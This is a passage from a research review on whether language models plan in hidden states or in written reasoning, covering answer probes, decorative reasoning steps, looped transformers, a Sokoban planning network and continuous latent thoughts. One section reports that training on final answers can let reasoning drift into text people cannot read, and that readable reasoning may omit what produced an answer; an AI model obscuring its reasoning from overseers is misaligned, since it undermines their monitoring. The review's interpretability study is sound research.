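On MMLU, a broad test that mainly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text indicated a choice. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe, the forced answers and the reader all began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so that model may write some unnecessary reasoning even on hard questions.

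Stopping generation as soon as the probe gave a confident prediction cut token use by 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. Still, backtracking and sudden realisations appeared in the text almost exclusively in answers where the probe also showed a large change of belief, although the two did not consistently happen at the same moment.

### What an answer probe may be reading

Models often mention several candidate answers while reasoning. If a model is about to write "Berlin", its hidden state must favour "Berlin", and a probe could detect this even if the model has not decided on its final answer. To separate upcoming mentions from decisions, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained one probe to predict the next candidate a model would mention and another to predict its final answer. They applied both at the token just before the model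 first mentioned a wrong candidate.

On artificial logic puzzles, what Qwen3.5-4B would mention next was readable 97% of the time, but its final answer was readable 22% of the time, barely above the 19% expected from guessing. In the conclusion, the final answer was readable no more often than chance 16 tokens before the model wrote it, 39% of the time four tokens before, and 86% of the time one token before.

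This could undermine the evidence for early decisions, but probably doesn't in Boppana and colleagues' case. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with its reasoning mode on, using a probe that reads all the reasoning so far, and found the final answer much easier to read than the next mention. That set-up resembles *Reasoning Theater*'s, where the forced answers are also evidence of early decisions and don't rely on a probe. On the logic puzzles, by contrast, the model apparently didn't have a readable answer until it had nearly finished writing.

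### Cutting and corrupting the text

Forced answers can also locate the sentence that settles the matter. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning off after each sentence and measured the model's confidence in the answer it then gave. With $p_i$ for its confidence after sentence $i$, the sentence's contribution is

$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}.$$

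The sentence with the largest contribution is called the *commitment boundary*. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest contribution was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually appeared suddenly. Gemma-4-26B reached this boundary after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. Before the boundary, the models often gave a different answer with some confidence and then dropped it, so they were revising their answers in the text. The text after the boundary still contained checks and expressions of doubt, but the answer hardly ever changed.

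The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics by up to five. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changed up to the boundary | Changed after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early reasoning clearly affects the answer. But the comparison somewhat exaggerates how much more it matters than the later reasoning. When the researchers corrupted the later part, the model could still read the intact early part, but when they corrupted the early part, it had no other reasoning to use. The study also excluded problems that the model solved without reasoning, so it can't show how often the model needs reasoning.

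Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored every step separately. They changed the numbers in a step slightly, asked for the answer straight afterwards, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too, then averaged the two:

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta P_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta P_{\text{altered}}|\big)$$

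The intact version tests whether the step is necessary, and the altered version tests whether the step can lead to the answer without reliable support. On mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and about 35% of steps from Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative.

That label is too strong for some of them. An early calculation may matter only because a later step uses it. If the researchers ask for the answer immediately, the model can't give it with or without the correct calculation, and the score is low. This may be part of the reason why later steps tended to score higher. Still, many low-scoring steps do seem to be dispensable once the reasoning exists. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy mostly intact, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Training Nemotron3-Nano-30B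 on such shortened reasoning cut its text on MATH from 732 to 488 tokens and kept accuracy at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a third.)

### Where the text is indispensable

The clearest evidence that writing out reasoning matters comes from comparing answers given with and without it. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) used five tests to compare a model answering directly, usually within 32 tokens, with the same model given up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with written reasoning.

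| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

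Direct accuracy also fell as problems within a test required more dependent steps, while accuracy with reasoning stayed roughly level, as expected if text makes up for limited depth. Kurtulush starts from a theorem about the number of steps a transformer can chain, but the theorem guarantees failure only for prompts of at least $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens, so it doesn't directly explain any of these results. The models may also have seen some of the knowledge questions in training, which would make reasoning look less useful on those questions. All three models date from 2024, and stronger ones can probably do more steps without writing them out.

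The extra tokens in written reasoning may help by giving the model more time to compute, regardless of their meaning. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda tested this in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) by inserting the same meaningless sequence, such as a list of animals, before every answer. Across 13 models and three tasks, this raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points in some cases and lowered it in others. It never matched ordinary written reasoning. A fixed list gives the model more positions at which to compute, but only words the model chooses can carry a result back to the first layer.

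*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that reasoning happens mainly in hidden states, partly because they often contain an answer before the text does. This fits easy questions. In long calculations, hidden states still work out every line, but without the text, most of those results wouldn't be available in time to work out the next one. A model can therefore need a written plan to reach its answer even if the plan doesn't fully explain how it got there.

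### Reasoning that people can't read

A written plan is easy to inspect only if the model writes it in ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, show that training on final answers puts no limit on how far the reasoning can drift from ordinary language. The reward depends on the answer, so coded text that leads to the same answer gets the same reward as a clear sentence. Training on examples of human-like reasoning does set a limit, because the model has to imitate them. In their experiments, drift occurred mainly on new kinds of problem that the original model could not solve, and separate training runs developed different habits.

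They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that it may be impossible to keep reasoning readable without making models worse. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it measures drift over the reasoning and the answer together. A model that becomes certain of the right answer counts as drifting from people, who sometimes answer wrongly, even if its reasoning stays in plain English. But as Sullivan and Koller point out, the words would then have to lead to answers that people wouldn't draw from them.

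Reasoning text can help a model even when people can't read it. Sullivan and Koller cite work in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced their performance. Such passages are closer to an internal sketch in one respect, because the model can use them but a person needs special tools to interpret them. Even readable reasoning leaves things out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the J-lens readout included "halfway" and "done", although the model wrote neither.

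### Internal state and written plan

| | Internal state | Written plan |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Remains in the cache, but only higher layers can read it, and later answers often ignore it | Remains word for word while the text is in the context |
| Revision | Layers can refine it at one token. Across tokens, experiments show revision in only a few tasks and models | The model can add a corrected version, but the old one stays and can still mislead it |
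| Capacity | 65,536 bits in name for 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers. About 4,900 were recoverable from one optimised input vector | At most 17 bits per token for this vocabulary, but the plan can be as long as the context allows |
| Serial depth | No more dependent updates than layers, though combining steps in pairs covers longer sequences | Another pass through all the layers with every token |
| Structure | Can represent boards, curves and relations between objects, though often only roughly or for one kind of task | Anything that sentences, lists or grids can express, but the model has to infer relations it didn't write |
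| Legibility | Researchers need probes or lenses, which can miss content or find content that the model doesn't use | People can usually read it, but it may leave out what produced the answer, and training can make it obscure |

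## Models built to revise a hidden state

An ordinary language model can revise a plan many times if it writes the plan down, but its depth limits how many times it can revise one in its activations. Some networks avoid this limit by feeding a hidden state back into layers that have already processed it. The best evidence of a revisable internal plan comes from such a network, which plays a puzzle game and has never processed any text.

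### A plan for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The DRC network has about 1.3 million parameters and learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, with a vector for every square in each of three layers. For every move, the network runs the three layers three times, updating the hidden state each time, and carries the final state over to the next move.

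Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict whether the player would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes that received only the board did much worse, so the network must have computed the routes itself. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, predicted a similar network's box movements up to 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy.

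Bush and colleagues tried to alter the network's plan in levels they designed with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the right direction to the start of the long one. With these edits in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases, and a box did in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. The researchers repeated the "never" edit before every move, so this experiment doesn't test whether an altered plan lasts. In the 2024 study, the network usually returned to a better plan once the editing stopped, possibly because the edits had covered only one square and left the rest of the old plan intact.

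The plan also improves with time. When Bush and colleagues kept the player still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the probes predicted the player's later moves more accurately. In the 2024 study, six such pauses raised the success rate by 4.7%. The network had also learned to walk in circles at the start of some levels, and its plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times.

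The board stays visible, so the network could in principle plan from scratch on every move. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues tested whether it does. They identified 59 "path channels" that record future moves, each with one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means a box on that square will go right. When they erased what these channels had carried over and let the network recompute them from the board, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The network evidently builds its plan over several moves and relies on what it has already built.

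The researchers could also read part of the procedure from the weights. Routes begin next to boxes and targets, and each update extends them a few squares, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another route can replace it. If a box could leave a square in two directions, the two routes suppress each other until only the slightly stronger one remains. Without the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

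This plan passes all four tests from the first section. Probes can decode it, edits to it change the moves, it lasts from move to move, and each version comes from the one before. Researchers are less sure whether to call the process a search. The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares complete plans by value, but reported this conclusion with low confidence. The 2025 study found competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them. The network could be revising its plan in either case.

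Sokoban is an unusually favourable case because the hidden state is laid out like the board, so a route fits naturally into it, whereas the plan for a paragraph has no comparable spatial layout.

### Putting the result back in

A *looped transformer* applies the same group of layers several times before it predicts a token. Let $x$ be the input, $z$ the hidden state and $f$ the repeated layers. Each loop replaces the old state with a new one:

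$$z \leftarrow f(z;\, x)$$

Suppose $z$ is a single number, $x$ is 3, and $f(z; x) = 0.5z + x$. Starting from 0, the loop gives 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on, approaching 6. If $z$ is 6, $f$ leaves it unchanged, because $0.5 \times 6 + 3 = 6$. Such a value is called a *fixed point*. Starting from 10, the loop gives 8, 7, 6.5, 6.25 and so on, approaching the same fixed point.

Not every loop settles. With $f = 2z + x$, the values grow without limit (0, 3, 9, 21), and with $f = -z + x$, they alternate between 0 and 3. A loop that left out $x$, such as $0.5z$, would settle at 0 whatever the prompt, so many looped models supply the input again on every pass.

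In this design, each state comes from the previous one, as revision requires. But if an experimenter changes $z$ from 4.5 to 10 partway through the example, the loop still ends near 6. The final state depends only on $x$, as it would if the model had regenerated the state from the text. To detect revision in a model like this, an experimenter has to examine the first few loops after the edit, or stop the loop before the state settles. If $f$ had several fixed points, an edit could have a lasting effect by pushing the state towards a different one.

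### From one loop to thirty-two

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on about 800 billion tokens. Much of the current work builds on it. Huginn repeats a block of four layers in a loop, with two layers before the loop and two after it, so a token passes through $4r + 4$ layers in $r$ loops, or 132 layers in 32 loops. The hidden state starts as random noise. The number of loops varied during training and averaged about 32, so the same model can run with more or fewer loops. The table shows its accuracy on three multiple-choice tests.

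| Loops | ARC-Easy (school science) | ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | MMLU (broad knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 23% | 23% |
| 8 | 66% | 33% | 25% |
| 16 | 68% | 34% | 29% |
| 32 | 70% | 38% | 31% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On school mathematics, the model solved no problems with one loop and 42% with 32 loops. One loop is a poor baseline because the model rarely ran with so few in training, so Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that passes through the middle layers just once. After training on 180 billion tokens, the twin solved 2% of the problems and the looped model solved 10%. The looped model did about 16 times as many layer computations per token, so the comparison shows that extra computation helps, but not that the model refines anything.

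The number of useful loops depends on the task. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The model apparently uses the later loops to take in more of the prompt.

A loop also doesn't guarantee that a model will revise its state. In an earlier failed training run, the model learned to ignore the incoming state and predicted text equally well with 1 loop and with 32.

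Looped models look less impressive beside ordinary models trained with similar amounts of computation. Training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on the same text. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough estimate that is close to the figure for OLMo-2, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens. OLMo-2 solved 66% of the same mathematics problems, compared with Huginn's 42%, but it had better training data, so this isn't a clean test of the design. Huginn also wrote out its reasoning on these problems, so its score doesn't show whether using 32 loops per token works better than writing about 16 times as many tokens with one loop each.

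### The same cycle in every loop

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran Huginn and three other looped models for up to 128 loops. In three of the four, the hidden state soon settled into a cycle. Each layer in the loop had its own fixed point, so the state changed from layer to layer but was the same at the end of every loop. The state of the fourth model, Ouro, which doesn't receive its input again in each loop, kept drifting.

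Ordinary transformers tend to work in stages. Early layers move information between tokens, middle layers represent the content in the form most useful for answering questions, and late layers predict the next token. In most of the looped models, each loop goes through similar stages. In Ouro, the early layers of later loops convert the state from a near-finished prediction back into a more general form, and the late layers turn it into a prediction again.

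In Huginn, at least, each loop through the stages builds on the previous one instead of starting over from the text. Probes for the answers to science questions became much more accurate over about the first ten loops and then levelled off. The model refines its state during those loops, and once the state has settled, further loops only reproduce it.

Running a model for more loops than it had in training is safer if its hidden state settles. Blayney and colleagues trained small models that differed mainly in how much of the old state each loop carried over. With a carry-over factor of 0.25, the models could run far beyond the 16 loops they had trained on. With a factor of 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse. The researchers leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

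More loops can make a model perform worse, even within the range it was trained for. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter programming model on 18 trillion tokens, each with a different fixed number of loops. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the version with one loop scored 43.0%, the version with two scored 64.4%, and the version with three scored 27.6%.

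The drop comes partly from a shortcut that lets the loops run almost in parallel. In the second and later loops, each token receives the previous token's hidden state instead of its own:

$$z_i^{(r)} = f\big(x_i + z_{i-1}^{(r-1)}\big)$$

Here $i$ is the token's position and $r$ is the loop. This mismatch does about the same harm in every loop, while the benefit shrinks after the second. The third loop's updates also partly reversed those of the second. These results strongly support using a second loop in this design, but the two-loop model also does twice as much computation as the one-loop model with the same number of weights. A fair test of the loop itself would compare it with an equally deep model.

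### Sixteen nodes in a ring

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Inside the Loop*. Their prompts list the links of a ring of 16 numbered nodes in random order, and the model has to follow the ring for up to 15 steps from a given node. The looped model ran a block of four layers eight times, while the ordinary model had 32 different layers and therefore eight times as many parameters. Under the same training, the looped model learned the task in all five runs and the ordinary model in none. With a lower learning rate, the ordinary model learned it in four of five.

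The two models also solved the task differently. In the looped model, probes could read the intermediate nodes one after another, a few layers apart, and a four-step answer was readable by the end of the fourth loop. In the ordinary model with the lower learning rate, none of these nodes was readable in the first 25 layers, and all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30. Sesodia and colleagues also inserted hidden states from a run that had started elsewhere on the same ring, then ran the remaining loops. This confirmed that the looped model uses the intermediate nodes to reach its answer.

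This is the best evidence that a looped transformer revises a state step by step, because each new node depends on the previous one and none of the intermediate nodes appear in the output. The process is still closer to a chain of separate results, like the silent sum, than to a sketch that gets better. The ability was also fragile. With 32 nodes, the looped model mastered the first six steps in one of three runs and at most one step in the others.

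Looped models don't always leave such a trail. *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) studied a 30-million-parameter model that chains up to ten invented facts. The answer typically appeared after one loop for one fact and after four loops for ten, with a sudden jump in its score. The facts in between were never readable through the model's output vocabulary, though they may have been present in another form that trained probes, like those Sesodia and colleagues used, could detect. The hidden state's direction turned by about 53 degrees when the answer appeared, but by only about 1 degree per loop eight loops later. Its length kept growing with almost no effect on the output, so continued change in a hidden state doesn't necessarily mean the model is still refining its answer.

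### Stopping when the state settles

A model could save computation by stopping once its state has settled. In the first numerical example, a rule that stops when the value changes by less than 1% would end the loop after seven steps. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, apply this idea to a puzzle-solving transformer with 7 million parameters. It stops when the largest change in the state, relative to the new state's largest entry, falls below a threshold $\tau$:

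$$\frac{\|z - f(z;x)\|_\infty}{\|f(z;x)\|_\infty} < \tau$$

The model uses more loops on harder puzzles. It outperformed similar small looped models on difficult sudokus and mazes, and at tracking rearrangements of five objects. But the rule detects only that the state has settled, and a model can settle on a wrong answer.

Some states circle a fixed point without reaching it. To prevent this, the model can *damp* its updates by mixing each new state with the old one. In the example that alternates between 0 and 3, averaging the two states gives the fixed point, 1.5.

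In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) found that the puzzle-solver's state often swings from side to side as it approaches a solution, and that these swings die away more slowly than its other movements. A swing that shrinks by a tenth per loop takes 44 loops to fall to 1% of its original size, while one that halves each loop takes seven. When Park and Rusch removed the swing once, close to the solution, the state settled sooner and the answer stayed the same. When they suppressed it throughout, including before the answer had stabilised, the model did worse, so the swing can be part of the computation early on.

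A model trained to refine its output in a loop may learn to do without the loop. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) designed a model in which an ordinary transformer proposes an output vector and a smaller network refines it until it reaches a fixed point. A version with 770 million parameters outperformed an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on twice as much text. During training, though, the transformer's proposal moved steadily closer to the fixed point, until the researchers could skip the refinement and use the proposal directly with little loss.

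Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also report that a 27-million-parameter version solved 91.4% of difficult sudokus, compared with 0% for models such as DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. The small model was trained on about 1,000 examples of the task, and those general-purpose models are far behind current ones, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether refining a hidden state is better than reasoning in text.

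### Continuous thoughts

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method for reasoning step by step without words. It feeds the model's final hidden state back as the next input, as Mirage does with its latent visual tokens. Each of these *continuous thoughts* takes one forward pass and allows as many further sequential steps as a written token does. The possible advantage is that the model doesn't have to pick one word at each step.

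Suppose a model is looking for a way from S to G, and S leads to A and B. A leads only to C, a dead end, while B leads to G. A model that writes its steps has to name A or B, and if it picks A it has to come back. A continuous thought could combine both options:

$$\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B \;\rightarrow\; \tfrac12 C + \tfrac12 G$$

After two thoughts, the goal is among the places reached, and the model never had to choose between A and B.

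*Reasoning by Superposition*, a theoretical paper from 2025, proves that a transformer can search a network of nodes in this way. It also analyzes the attention patterns and hidden states of a trained model and finds that the model represented several search paths at once, although its training examples showed only the best path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation. During training, a score that measures how strongly the model follows locally matching links stays within limits. If the score grew indefinitely, the model might become certain of one branch before it had reason to.

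A model can represent several options without exploring each of them. Ordinary models also represent alternatives before they choose, such as "rabbit" and "habit", or the correct route that a path-finding model does not write down. A mixture of options in a continuous thought could be the same kind of uncertainty. To test this, an experimenter could remove B from the first thought and check whether G disappears from the second while C remains. Space is also a problem, because if every node leads to two new ones, one vector has to hold 1,024 options after ten steps. Experiments with latent visual tokens give another reason for caution, because random noise often worked about as well as the model's own vectors.

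Hao and colleagues report that Coconut outperforms written reasoning on some logic problems that require a lot of search, and offers a better balance between accuracy and the number of steps. This is the most direct evidence that unwritten reasoning can be more efficient than text, but it covers only some tasks and doesn't show that parallel search explains the advantage.

### Drafts that change all at once

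Text diffusion models revise a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. They learn by repairing damaged text. To write, they start from a completely damaged passage and improve it over several steps. They can usually use tokens at the end of the passage when choosing tokens at the beginning. Whether such a model can change a token after placing it depends on the type of damage.

| Type of diffusion | Starting point | Can it change a token it has already placed? |
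|---|---|---|
| Standard masked | Blanks | No, it only fills the remaining blanks |
| Masked, with remasking | Blanks | Yes, by turning the token back into a blank |
| Uniform | Random tokens | Yes, on any pass |
| Continuous | Random vectors | Yes, until it converts the vectors into tokens |
| Block by block | One damaged block at a time | Only in the current block, if the method used there allows it |

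Suppose a draft contains *The lamp is on the table by the window*, but the model's later predictions favor *door* over *window*. A standard masked model cannot change *window* once it has placed it, whereas a uniform model can replace it with *door* and adjust the rest of the passage on the next pass.

In most of these types, the draft is made of tokens, so it is closer to a written plan than to an internal sketch. The model revises the text on each pass and typically recomputes its hidden states from the new draft. Continuous diffusion is closer to an internal sketch because its draft is made of vectors until the end. It also resembles a looped transformer. Geiping and colleagues tried adding fresh noise in every loop, as some diffusion models do, but this didn't help in their early experiments.

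Diffusion saves time by working on many tokens at once, but this means the model does fewer computations in sequence. A 32-layer model that writes 200 tokens in 20 passes performs $32 \times 20 = 640$ layer computations in sequence, compared with 6,400 if it writes them one at a time. A diffusion model with few passes may therefore be at a disadvantage on problems with many dependent steps, even though it can correct its draft.

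### Recurrence by depth and by step

Mozer and colleagues classify these designs by where the model feeds the state back, which is to an earlier layer in recurrence by *depth* and to the next part of the text in recurrence by *step*. They also compare the number of input tokens with the number of recurrent steps, counting a step only if it prevents the model from processing all the tokens in parallel during training. The table gives an example of each type.

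| Recurrence | More than one token per step | One token per step | More than one step per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Looped transformer | Recirculation | No known example |
| Step | Block-recurrent transformer | Linear attention | DeltaProduct |
| Depth and step | Recurrent memory transformer | Feedback transformer | Coconut |

In a standard looped transformer, all the tokens go through the first loop together, then the second. It therefore amounts to an ordinary transformer with more layers, some of which share weights, so the depth limit still applies. Huginn has 132 layers when run with 32 loops, so it can't track more than 132 dependent moves of a table one at a time. Doubling the loops raises the limit to 260. Mozer and colleagues conclude that looping in depth alone can't track a state indefinitely.

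The parallel loops in LoopCoder-v2 are also subject to this limit, although they pass each token's state to the next. The state moves forward one token per loop, so in the two-loop version it reaches only the next token. Geiping and colleagues went further by starting Huginn's loop at each new token from the previous token's final state instead of from noise. This creates a path from the end of the network back to its beginning at every token. The model then needed one or two fewer loops per token on average, but that is not evidence that it carried a plan forward.

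Many linear recurrent layers update a state at each step but are no better at tracking states than an ordinary transformer. A small change, such as letting a layer multiply its state by a negative number, can help. A layer that multiplies its state by −1 at every 1 in a string of digits can track whether the number of 1s is odd or even with a single number, however long the string is. Such layers can still process all the tokens in parallel during training, but they can't perform every kind of update.

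If the hidden state can be updated in arbitrary ways, each token must wait for the previous one even during training, which is slow for large models. Mozer and colleagues suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding recurrence later, or passing the state on once per sentence instead of once per token. The Sokoban network has recurrence by both depth and step, with three rounds of updates per move. It could be trained this way because it is tiny and its games are short, capped at 120 moves in the tests.
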